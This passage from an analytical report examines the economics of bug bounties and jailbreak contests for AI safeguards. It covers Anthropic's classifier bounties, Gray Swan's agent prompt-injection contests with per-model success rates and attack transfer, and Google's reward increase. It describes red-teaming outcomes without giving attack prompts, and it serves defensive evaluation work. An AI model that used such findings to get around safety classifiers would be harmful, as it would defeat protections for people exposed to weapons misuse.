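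Gal-Or and colleagues also show that whenever the best bounty is above zero, the developer makes more profit with a programme than without one. This follows from the model's setup, because the developer can always offer nothing and so offers a bounty only when it expects to be better off. The result doesn't show that real programmes pay for themselves.

An example shows how small the gain can be. Suppose there are five expert testers and five attackers, and a 50% chance that a serious flaw remains. A breach would cost the developer $1 million and earn the attacker $400,000, and a tester who reports the flaw gains reputation worth $100,000. With search costs that make $200,000 the best bounty, the results are:

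| | No bounty | $200,000 bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance an attacker is first, if a flaw remains | 67% | 56% |
| Expected breach loss | $333,000 | $278,000 |
| Expected bounty payment | $0 | $44,000 |
| Expected total cost | $333,000 | $322,000 |

The bounty prevents $55,000 of expected breach losses, but the developer keeps only about $11,000 of that after paying testers. The programme's other costs could easily exceed this amount. Vendr estimates that platform fees start at $100,000 a year, although a real programme would normally cover many possible flaws. Gal-Or and colleagues acknowledge that some firms may sensibly decide against a programme because of its fixed costs.

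Secrecy could be worth more to the developer than the faster search. In the model, testers without a programme may publish a flaw before the developer has fixed it, while those in a programme never do. If early publication costs the developer a tenth as much as a breach, preventing it saves the developer in the example about $17,000, compared with $11,000 from the faster search. The model includes only the developer's profit, although users might prefer to know about the flaw so that they can protect themselves.

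A programme may also lead the developer to release its product earlier, because the bounty reduces the expected cost of any remaining flaws. Users would then get a product with more flaws at launch, which could offset some of the safety benefit. Gal-Or and colleagues caution that this result depends on the developer being able to check reports and ship repairs quickly. They recommend using bounties alongside thorough internal testing, not in place of it.

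### Why keeping testers out can backfire

The basic model assumes that reading reports costs nothing. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) adds a triage cost that grows with testers' total effort. It also adds a cost of taking part, which represents the barriers that bounty platforms have introduced in response to large numbers of poor AI-written reports. For example, Cantina asks testers for a deposit that they lose if they submit spam, and Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until they earn their first reward.

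These barriers affect only the testers, because criminals don't submit reports. When the barriers rise, testers leave until those who remain can again expect to earn enough. Oyama and colleagues give an example, with numbers they chose, in which a higher barrier cuts the pool from 25.81 expert testers to 8.79 (the model allows fractions of a person), while the number of attackers stays at ten. The remaining testers face less competition and each search about 17% harder, but total search effort still falls by 60%. Attackers reach serious flaws first about 41% more often.

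Whether the developer gains depends on its triage burden, the amount it spends checking reports per unit of search effort. The table shows the developer's total cost from breaches, bounties and triage, in the economic model's units.

| Triage burden | Cost before the barrier | Cost after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.177 |
| 0.20 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.062 |
| 0.40 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.053 |

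With no triage burden, the barrier raises expected breach losses by about 3.6 and saves about 2.4 in bounties, so the developer loses roughly 1.2. As the triage burden grows, having fewer reports to check saves more. The barrier breaks even at a burden of about 0.211 and helps above that.

Barriers do the most harm when a breach is most expensive, because each flaw an attacker finds first costs more, while the saving on checking a report stays the same. With no triage burden, the barrier costs the developer 0.51 when a breach costs 10, 1.18 when it costs 30, and 11.01 when it costs 100. The last figure is so high partly because the announced bounty is no longer enough to keep any testers searching.

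These results assume that the developer leaves its bounty unchanged. A developer that adjusts its bounty never gains from the barrier under the main set of numbers, because it could get fewer reports by offering less money. At a triage burden of 0.20, it would raise its bounty from 17.34 to 19.67 in response to the barrier. This would keep 42% of the testers, but the developer's total cost would still rise.

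The model probably understates the benefits of barriers, because none of the reports in it are spam. Barriers that mostly keep out spam would reduce triage costs without losing many real findings. Oyama and colleagues also assume that attackers gain about three times as much from a flaw as testers do. If attackers gain less than that, the barrier becomes worthwhile at a lower triage burden, somewhere between 0.03 and 0.20. Testers and attackers may also look for different flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite research from RAND, a US policy institute, in which the chance that two parties had found the same flaw was under 1% within 90 days and about 40% over 14 years. If the two groups rarely find the same flaws, losing some testers does little to help attackers.

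A developer can check part of this in its own records. Attackers can't pick up more flaws than testers stop reporting, so a barrier has definitely helped if its savings exceed the number of valid serious reports lost times the cost of a breach. Suppose a new rule saves $300,000 a year and leads to two fewer valid serious reports. The rule has paid for itself if a breach costs less than $150,000. If a breach costs more, the developer can't tell from this test whether the rule helped.

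The developer shouldn't judge the programme by how well the remaining testers are doing. In the model, each tester's chance of being first rises from 1.69% to 2.30%, so the programme may look healthier even as attackers find more flaws.

### One large prize or several

Contest sponsors must decide how to divide a fixed pool of prize money, a question that bounties mostly avoid. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2000) models a sponsor that wants to maximize the total effort of contestants with different abilities. A second prize encourages contestants of middling ability, who have little hope of coming first. But it makes the best contestants try less hard, because they lose less by coming second.

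The sponsor should put all the money into one prize if a contestant's tenth hour of work is no harder to give up than the first, but several prizes may be better if each hour is harder to give up than the last. The second case seems more realistic for testers who have jobs, since they can easily spare a few evenings but not a whole month.

The answer can change if the sponsor cares only about the best entry. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) finds that one prize is better than two when the contestants are equally skilled and the result depends partly on luck. When skill matters most, either could be better, depending on how skill varies among the contestants.

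Neither goal quite fits red-teaming, because a developer gets nothing from effort that finds no flaws but wants more than the single best attack. Dividing the money according to results may suit it better. *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) describes an experiment in which more people entered, and they achieved more in total, when the prize was divided in proportion to results than when the winner took it all. A contest that pays for each distinct flaw works in a similar way if the judges can tell a new flaw from a reworded one.

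### Open or restricted entry

Early contest theory favoured small contests. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, concludes that a sponsor should limit entry because each researcher tries less hard as the number of rivals grows. Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, find that the best number of competitors is two for a large class of contests. Two well-matched rivals still compete, and each has a good enough chance of winning to make hard work worthwhile.

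Terwiesch and Xu reach a different answer for problems that people solve by trial and error. Each contestant makes fewer attempts as others join, but the total number of attempts still rises. Suppose the prize is $50,000 and each attempt costs a tester $100 worth of time. Their formula gives:

| Testers | Attempts by each | Attempts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 125 | 250 |
| 10 | 45 | 450 |
| 100 | About 5 | 495 |

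If a developer cares only about the best result and extra testers cost it nothing, it should let everyone in. But most of the benefit comes from the first few testers. Going from 10 testers to 100 adds only 10% more attempts and gives the developer 90 more people to vet. Many of those 90 might not enter anyway. If applying and setting up takes $500 worth of a tester's time, only about ten people can enter before the next one would expect to lose money.

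Attempts aren't equally useful, though, and a larger group may include someone with an unusual idea. This benefit of diversity is a large part of Terwiesch and Xu's case for open entry. It seems relevant to jailbreaks, since a chemist and a linguist might attack the same safeguard in different ways.

Strong testers may also respond to competition differently from weak ones. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, which corrects mistakes in Terwiesch and Xu's theory, shows that some highly skilled contestants may work harder when more people enter, because they expect to need a better result to win. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, by Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, supports this with data on 2,775 contestants in 755 programming contests that assigned people to groups at random. Most contestants did worse when they had more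 rivals, but the most skilled did better. Opening a contest to more people may therefore be less harmful than the early theory suggests if the sponsor mainly needs its best testers to succeed.

Attackers also search for flaws, which further complicates bounties. Gal-Or and colleagues find that a developer with a private programme should invite fewer expert testers than there are attackers. Their formula gives about 5 testers for 10 attackers and 50 for 100. Few developers could apply this directly, because they don't know how many people are attacking them. The result still suggests that a developer should invite more testers when it sees more attacks, if it can check the extra reports.

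A universal jailbreak for biology safeguards could be dangerous in the wrong hands, so the developer also has to consider what a successful tester will learn. None of these economic models includes this reason to vet testers. A developer could still vary the restrictions by target, opening harmless test tasks to anyone and limiting dangerous ones to invited testers.

### When the payer is also the judge

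A developer that runs its own bounty decides which models testers may attack, what counts as a success and how much to pay. It may also benefit if nobody succeeds, because it can tell customers and regulators that its safeguards withstood outside testing. Testers have little protection against an unfair decision, especially when the grading rubric is secret, as Anthropic's is.

Saving the $50,000 reward is probably a weak motive for a company that takes in that much in under a minute. A serious flaw could cost it far more by delaying a product or forcing it to add filters that annoy customers. If a delay cost OpenAI 1% of one day's revenue, the loss would be about $1.1 million, more than twenty times the reward.

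The developer still has good reason to learn about flaws privately, since it may suffer if an attacker finds them first. The conflict is more serious when the developer uses the results to persuade others. It could run a programme that attracts few testers and excludes its weakest product, then truthfully announce that nobody won.

An announcement that nobody won a prize should change people's minds only a little, unless the programme was likely to find a flaw. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an 80% chance that a model has a universal jailbreak, and that the programme had a 30% chance of finding one if it existed. When nobody wins, the outsider's estimate should fall to about 74%. If the programme had a 90% chance instead, the estimate should fall to about 29%. A developer that wants credit for a clean result therefore needs to show how hard people tried.

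Reputation gives the developer some reason to judge fairly, because testers who feel cheated can work elsewhere. Gal-Or and colleagues consider what happens when a developer sometimes wrongly downgrades serious flaws. If testers expect a fifth of serious flaws to be downgraded, the developer has to offer 25% more to give them the same incentive. However, testers can react only to bad decisions they know about, and a non-disclosure agreement may stop them from comparing experiences.

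Published rules also help, but someone still has to apply them. Google's software bounty publishes the maximum reward for each kind of flaw and the reasons for bonuses and penalties. Google's own reviewers still decide the final amounts, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025). Someone also has to judge the answers to OpenAI's fixed set of biology questions.

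A contest with a guaranteed prize pool removes the sponsor's motive to save on rewards. Taylor points out that sponsors often can't contract for research in the usual way, because they can't observe the work and a court can't verify the results. A tournament avoids this problem by promising the winner a fixed prize. Since the sponsor pays the same amount whoever wins, it saves nothing by marking every entry down. The sponsor could still choose easy targets or play down the results.

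Outside judges address more of the conflict of interest. The UK and US government institutes that judged Gray Swan's 2025 contest had no product to protect, although developers sponsored the contest. Judges also need access to the model and enough expertise to assess the answers, which in biology may mean handling dangerous information. Even a fair judge can't correct for a model that the developer left out of the test.

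### How well the assumptions fit AI models

In the race model, the outcome depends on who finds a flaw first. If a tester reports it before an attacker finds it, the developer fixes it and attackers can no longer use it. The model fits jailbreaks less well because they have many variants. Suppose 20 techniques would each break a safeguard, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding each one. The attacker then has an 88% chance of finding at least one. Removing a single technique lowers this only to 86%, but a repair that stops half of them lowers it to 65%. The value of a report therefore depends heavily on whether the developer can use it to make a broader repair.

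Attackers also don't have to race each other, as they do in Gal-Or and colleagues' model, where the first attacker to exploit a flaw alerts the developer, which then closes it to everyone else. Someone who uses a jailbreak to get harmful instructions may leave no visible damage, so the developer might not notice if its monitoring misses the conversation. The attacker could keep using the technique or share it with others, who could copy it without searching for their own. A tester who finds the same technique later can still help by getting it fixed, but the model leaves out this benefit because it rewards only the first discovery.

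The benefit of a bounty also depends on when the testing happens. When testers attack safeguards that the developer hasn't released, as in Anthropic's first two bounties, outside attackers have no access yet, so the benefit comes from fixing the flaw before the race starts. After release, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can usually change the safeguards for all users at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can't.

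AI tools can also make it easier for both attackers and testers to search for flaws. If the tools help attackers more, Gal-Or and colleagues' model implies that the developer should offer a larger bounty. But the model measures attackers' gains in money, which fits ransomware gangs better than people who want to cause a disease outbreak. Harder targets and lower profits may discourage the gangs but have little effect on someone with a political or personal motive.

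Finally, much of the harm from a misused AI model could fall on people who are neither its developer nor its customers. The economic model includes only the developer's own losses, so the bounty it produces is too low once other people's losses are included. In the earlier example, a breach cost the developer $1 million and the best bounty was $200,000. If the breach also cost outsiders $200,000, a developer that treated their losses as its own would offer $300,000. In a biological attack, outsiders could lose far more than the developer would have to pay.

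## What jailbreak contests found

Anthropic has published the results of two large attempts to break its classifiers. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the first, and one team found one in the second. Gray Swan's contests for AI agents have produced tens of thousands of successful attacks, but succeeding was much easier, because an attacker only had to get an agent to take one forbidden action.

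### Two months without a universal jailbreak

In Anthropic's first test, people tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak answered. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and none got all ten answers with a single jailbreak. The test used prototype classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that Anthropic has since replaced.

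According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, but fewer than half of those invited became active, defined as sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times. The 3,000-hour figure is cautious. The researchers estimated each tester's time from usage logs and adjusted the total using testers' own reports. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. If testers exaggerated their hours, all of these hour figures are too high.

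An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a version of the model without safeguards would give. Testers sent in 113 reports, and nine had qualifying answers to more than six questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, no report had qualifying answers to more than five. The best tester reached six by combining several reports.

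Partial success matters less if the attacker needs every answer. If making a weapon takes ten steps and an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, which they describe as illustrative, to argue that the classifiers could make a long process far harder to complete. But an attacker could look up a missing step elsewhere, so six answers out of ten may be more useful than this calculation implies.

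But the scores probably overstate what testers got from the models. The researchers found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading, which rewarded long answers full of loosely related technical detail.

The prototype's bigger problem was that it would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. The test therefore showed that classifiers could make universal jailbreaks hard to find, but not that they could do so without refusing more ordinary requests than users would accept.

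Anthropic paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys about testers' hours. The remaining $92,000 or so went to people who had only partly succeeded, which is about $800 per report submitted. If Anthropic had paid only for a universal jailbreak, it would have owed no rewards, but it might have received far fewer reports.

One of those reports, which at first looked like a universal jailbreak, revealed that the software was letting through up to 128 tokens (short chunks of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone could easily have missed this fault.

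### The public test

On 3 February 2025 Anthropic put a demo online and invited the public to attack it. The demo had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Two days later Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. By 10 February, 339 participants had spent about 3,700 hours on the demo and had more than 300,000 chat interactions with it.

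Nobody passed all eight levels of Anthropic's jailbreak challenge in the first five days, but four teams did in the last two. One team used a universal jailbreak, a second used one that was borderline universal, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four teams a total of $55,000, which was $25,000 more than it had promised, because it chose to reward the two teams that had missed out on the original prizes.

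The two tests differed in almost every respect:

| | First test | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| Who could enter | 405 invited people | Anyone |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after hearing which answers had passed | Quick results from an automatic grader |
| Rewards offered | Up to $15,000 per report, by number of answers | $10,000 and $20,000 for the first to finish |
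| Estimated hours | 3,000 or more | 3,700 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The classifiers were probably different too. By the time of the demo, Anthropic had built a version that refused far fewer harmless requests, and had tested it on questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic didn't state outright in its announcement that the demo used this version. If it did, the public broke something close to a usable product, and the second result would be more relevant to users than the first.

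Anthropic points out two ways the demo was easier to break than a real product. The grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas with a real product it could have investigated suspicious users and updated its safeguards. Those are fair points, but a real attacker can also keep trying for more than a week.

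### What the prize money bought

The public test cost Anthropic about $162 in prizes per participant ($55,000 divided by 339), $0.18 per chat interaction, and roughly $15 per hour of testing. The first test cost more, at about $519 per active participant and $20 per hour on the central estimate, mainly because Anthropic paid for partial successes.

The public test may have had more than 339 participants. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first level, the same as its total for the whole demo, so the total probably leaves out anyone who tried the first question and failed. If so, the prize cost per person would be even lower.

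These averages leave out computing, staff time and whatever HackerOne charged. If five employees each spent ten days on the test at $1,500 a day, their time cost $75,000, more than all the prizes. The automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% on one question, so staff had to spend time regrading the entries of two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

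Participants also spent 3,700 hours on the contest, and all but four teams earned nothing. At $50 an hour, that time would be worth $185,000, more than three times what Anthropic paid.

Anthropic also couldn't count on buying more testing at $162 per person. The same prizes would have cost about $18 per person if 3,000 people had taken part and $1,100 if only 50 had. A low cost per participant mostly shows that the demo drew many people, not how many of them had a real chance of winning.

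### What a null result proves

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the first test. One may still have existed, but the result limits how easy it could have been to find.

Suppose every hour of testing has the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak. If testers find them at a rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is

e^(−rT)

The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which this chance equals 5%. That rate is very close to 3/T, so 3,000 hours without a find gives an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of finding nothing would have been less than 5%.

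The central estimate of 4,720 hours gives a bound of about one per 1,600 hours. The ends of the confidence interval give one per 1,100 and one per 2,500, so the bound varies by more than a factor of two depending on the estimate of hours.

Even one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours isn't very reassuring. A hundred people working ten hours each would find one on average, and could share it with everyone else.

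The public test is consistent with this bound. At one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, its participants would have found 3.7 on average, and they found one. Although the two tests appear to agree, there are several reasons to doubt the assumption of a constant rate.

All four winning teams in Anthropic's contest finished in the last two of its seven days. If participants had spread their hours evenly over the week and their chance of success per hour had never changed, the probability of this would be (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%. Participants may have worked harder towards the end, especially since Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day. If 60% of the hours fell in the last two days, the probability rises to 13%. Learning probably mattered too, because participants had to pass seven levels before the eighth, and they presumably understood the classifiers better by then.

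If testers learn as they go, 3,000 hours from many people isn't equivalent to 3,000 hours from a few. Active participants in the first test averaged about 16 hours each on the lower estimate and 26 on the central one. In a later Anthropic bounty, the universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours to find, by testers' own accounts. If a jailbreak always takes 27 hours to find, 150 people who each give up after 20 hours will never find it, while 30 people who each work for 100 hours might find it many times. Both groups put in 3,000 hours, so the formula gives the same bound for each.

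Testers also differ in skill. All 339 participants in the public test passed the first level, but only about 1% passed all eight. Suppose that experts did 100 of the 3,000 hours in the first test and that nobody else had a realistic chance. The bound for experts is then 3/100, or one universal jailbreak per 33 hours. The original bound still applies to another group with the same mix of skills, but a determined attacker may be closer in skill to the experts than to the average participant.

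The bound applies only to the prototype that people attacked. It blocked almost half of all traffic, so it probably blocked many attacks that a more permissive system would let through. Anthropic had to change it before release, and the first test can't show how the replacement would have performed.

The null result still rules out the worst case, in which an ordinary tester could find a universal jailbreak in a weekend. If that were possible, 183 people would almost certainly have found several in two months.

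### How the classifiers changed

Anthropic's updated classifiers still blocked most jailbreaks but refused far fewer requests than the earlier version. In an automated test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, the attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. Refusals on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which wasn't statistically significant. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs.

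Further testing showed that this design could miss harm that was obvious only from reading the question and answer together, because its classifiers judged them separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three successive replacements, all of which read the answer alongside the question. The first was more expensive to run. The later two saved money by running an inexpensive check on every exchange and passing only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

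Anthropic ran bounties on all four systems, with top rewards between $25,000 and $35,000. The researchers counted a flaw as high-risk if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (old system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
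| Old, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | Four | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | One | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | None | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | None | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The three newer systems together had 8 high-risk flaws in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the old system's rate. This is fairly good evidence of an improvement, although Anthropic also changed some of the questions and rewards.

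The evidence that the final system is safer than the two-stage one is much weaker, because it depends on a single flaw. If the two systems were equally easy to break, testers would have found one flaw or none in 198,000 attempts on the final system about 48% of the time.

The lack of universal jailbreaks found in the final system is also weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, so even if they found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, the upper bound on that rate is about one per 580 hours. Anthropic's first test gave a tighter bound.

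Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, despite 569,000 attempts. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. If Anthropic had relied on the bounty alone, it would have missed these jailbreaks.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, measured from the 0.38% rate in early 2025. Compared with the old system in the table, the drop is only about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The gain in cost is clearer, since Anthropic estimates that the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model, down from 23.7%.

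It's hard to say how much of this progress came from prize programmes. Anthropic promised to use the results of the public test in later versions, and the bounties gave it a way to compare designs. But it also had help from the UK and US government institutes and from FAR.AI, a research organisation. The engineers also found ways to run the classifiers with much less compute, with little help from testers.

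Anthropic also learned from its bounties that testers sent in better reports after it gave them sample questions with the grading criteria for each. It stopped giving testers credits for its paid service and instead gave them access to a special version of the model, partly to prevent misuse. Some people may have joined for the free access, so the researchers counted only attempts from accounts that had more than 5% of their queries blocked.

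### Contests for AI agents

Gray Swan's largest contest with published results ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute among its sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives the prize pool as $171,800. Participants attacked 22 models, including some not yet released, in 44 simulated jobs. In one, the agent worked as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker tried to make it reveal another patient's details. Participants couldn't see the models' names. The prizes rewarded total successes, speed and being the first to break a model.

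Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. The prize money came to about $86 per participant and less than $3 per successful attack. Anthropic's public test paid far more per success, $55,000 for one universal jailbreak, mostly because its standard for success was stricter. The universal jailbreak had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, while an attack in the contest only had to make an agent break one rule in one simulated job.

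Participants broke every model on every type of task. On average, they succeeded in 12.7% of sessions and 3.4% of individual attempts. The session rate is higher because people often tried several times in one session. Indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. Claude models were the hardest to break. Larger and more capable models weren't consistently safer. OpenAI's o3 may look worse than it was because it was added late, when participants already had techniques that worked on other models.

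Some of the 62,000 successes weren't real. Computer programs and AI judges assessed attempts first, and in one case they accepted the word "week-end", repeated many times, as a passage of French. Participants could appeal to stronger AI judges and then to staff at the UK institute. But they had no reason to appeal successes they didn't deserve, so the appeals would mostly have corrected errors that made the total too low.

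Gray Swan followed this with a smaller contest on indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
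| Share of attempts that succeeded | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money per success | $2.77 | $4.63 |

Agents may have improved between the two contests even though the success rates were similar. The second contest used different models and a stricter test. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing.

Some models were much harder to break than others. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Safety seemed to depend more on who had trained the model than on how capable it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, got similar scores on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only about half as often.

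A 0.5% success rate is still a problem for an agent that reads thousands of web pages and emails. However, these rates probably overstate the danger in one way, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. The organisers also asked developers to switch off their classifiers, so the results cover only the models and could be quite different for the finished products.

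Successes rose almost in a straight line with the number of attempts, as they would if the discovery rate were constant. This is limited evidence for that assumption, because people could reuse a technique and count each new success. For a few models, successes started to climb faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, perhaps because someone had found a technique that worked widely. Skill was also very unequal. Five groups of nearly identical attacks worked in several scenarios, and each of the four most widely effective groups came from a single person.

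### Who learns from a shared contest

Developers that sponsor a contest together learn different amounts from it. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5.

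A developer with a weak model can therefore learn a lot from attacks on a strong one, but the strong model's developer learns little from attacks on the weak one, so the safest developer has the least reason to share its findings, even though they would help other companies' users the most. Gray Swan gave each developer in the contest the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the full set only to the UK and US government institutes.

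It isn't clear how much the developers gained from this data. In the reruns, attacks worked on Google's newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But nobody had designed any of those attacks for Gemini 3 Pro, which would make it look safer than it was, and Google may have improved it for reasons unrelated to the contest.

Gray Swan has since repeated the contest with new models and scenarios. It ran five more rounds between early 2026 and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the developer Reflection AI. The latest version is a $300,000 contest that opened in October. Its sponsors are Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Contestants attack agents together with the software that surrounds them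 in real products, which should make the results more realistic.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. In the first contest, in 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill because the tester has to set up a realistic environment. If the number of capable testers keeps shrinking, surviving a contest will be less impressive than surviving the same number of hours was in 2024, even if the prize is much larger.

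## What happened when a bounty raised its rewards

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main software bounty from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google Research, used the company's internal records to see what changed. Over the next six months, testers found about 35% more bugs a month than before, and ten times as many in the most important products. The evidence that the money caused the overall rise is weak, but the evidence that it caused the rise in the most valuable bugs is stronger.

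### Before and after July 2024

Google's rewards had hardly changed since 2013. The company then raised them most for important products and left them unchanged for minor ones. For a bug that lets an attacker run code on Google's servers, the maximum rose from $31,337 to $75,000 in an ordinary Google product but stayed at $5,000 in a low-priority one. Two Google engineers explained that the company's systems had become more secure and that bugs took longer to find, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals major increase in bug bounty rewards*. Part of the increase may therefore have only made up for harder work. One of those engineers, Krzysztof Kotowicz, also co-wrote the study, so the study isn't an outside check on Google's decision.

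Wang and colleagues counted 957 bugs from 487 testers between January 2023 and December 2024, covering 18 months before the increase and six months after it. They counted each confirmed vulnerability once, however many people reported it, and left out those from grants and special events. They compared these with bugs from two other Google bounties, one for open-source software and one for ways to abuse Google's products, whose rewards had stayed similar since 2022. Those two had 367 bugs from 199 testers.

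In the simplest test, a comparison of averages, the main bounty went from about 37 bugs a month before rewards rose to about 50 afterward. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 4 to 22. But the average could have risen even if rewards had stayed the same. If the count had grown steadily by one bug a month over the two years, the last six months would have averaged 12 more bugs a month than the first 18.

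The researchers therefore also looked for a jump when the rewards rose. They fitted one line to the monthly bug counts before July and another to the later ones, then measured the gap between the two lines in July. The gap was 13 bugs, but the interval runs from about 3 fewer to 29 more, so there may have been no jump.

Any effect might also be gradual rather than a sudden jump, because someone who starts looking in July might find nothing until autumn. Wang and colleagues therefore checked whether the count began to climb faster. It seemed to, by an extra 3.7 bugs each month, but the interval around that estimate also includes zero. In a further test, two separate lines fitted the data clearly better than a single one. This suggests that something changed around July, but not that the higher reward caused it.

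### Other explanations for the overall rise

The two comparison bounties also grew, from 14.9 to 16.5 bugs a month, or 11%. If the main bounty had grown at the same rate without a reward increase, it would have reached about 41 bugs a month, which leaves about 9 of the 13 extra bugs unexplained.

In October 2024, Google also moved its cloud products into a separate bounty with similar rewards. Wang and colleagues treated the two as one programme, which makes sense because together they covered the same products throughout. But when they removed every cloud bug, leaving 500, the overall increase disappeared. The launch of the cloud bounty may itself have attracted testers. The remaining products may also have done worse because Google gave a few of its best testers a large grant in December, which took their attention away from ordinary bug hunting.

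Even with the cloud bugs excluded, the study found increases in bugs from the most important products and in reports of unusually high quality. These are the study's most useful results for anyone setting a reward.

### How strongly testers responded

Elasticity is the percentage change in bugs found divided by the percentage change in reward. Doubling the reward increases the number of bugs found by 20% if the elasticity is 0.2 and triples it if the elasticity is 2.

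Wang and colleagues calculated elasticities for all bugs and for three groups of valuable ones. High-severity bugs are ones reviewers rated high or critical for the damage an attack could do. High-merit bugs came from reports that reviewers marked as exceptional, often because the finding was both new and well explained. The highest-impact targets are the products in Google's top tier, where a flaw could have global effects. The figures marked "about" follow from other numbers in the study.

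| Bugs | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in average payment | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | About 37 | About 50 | About 170% | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High severity | About 10 | About 16 | About 200% | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 5.7 | 128% | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| Highest-impact targets | 0.3 | 3.3 | 124% | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| Comparison bounties | 14.9 | 16.5 | 76% | 0.14 | −0.70 to 1.80 |

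The elasticity of 7.24 is based on very few bugs. Testers found six bugs in the highest-impact targets in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after. At a constant rate, six or seven of the 26 would have been found after the increase, so luck is unlikely to explain the rise. The size of the rise is much less certain, since 12 earlier bugs instead of six would have reduced the elasticity to about 3.2.

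The low starting point also explains much of the difference in elasticity between the groups. Elasticity was far lower for high-severity bugs than for the highest-impact targets, but high-severity bugs rose by more, 5.6 a month compared with about 3. Testers were already finding about ten high-severity bugs a month, so the same number of extra bugs is a much smaller percentage increase.

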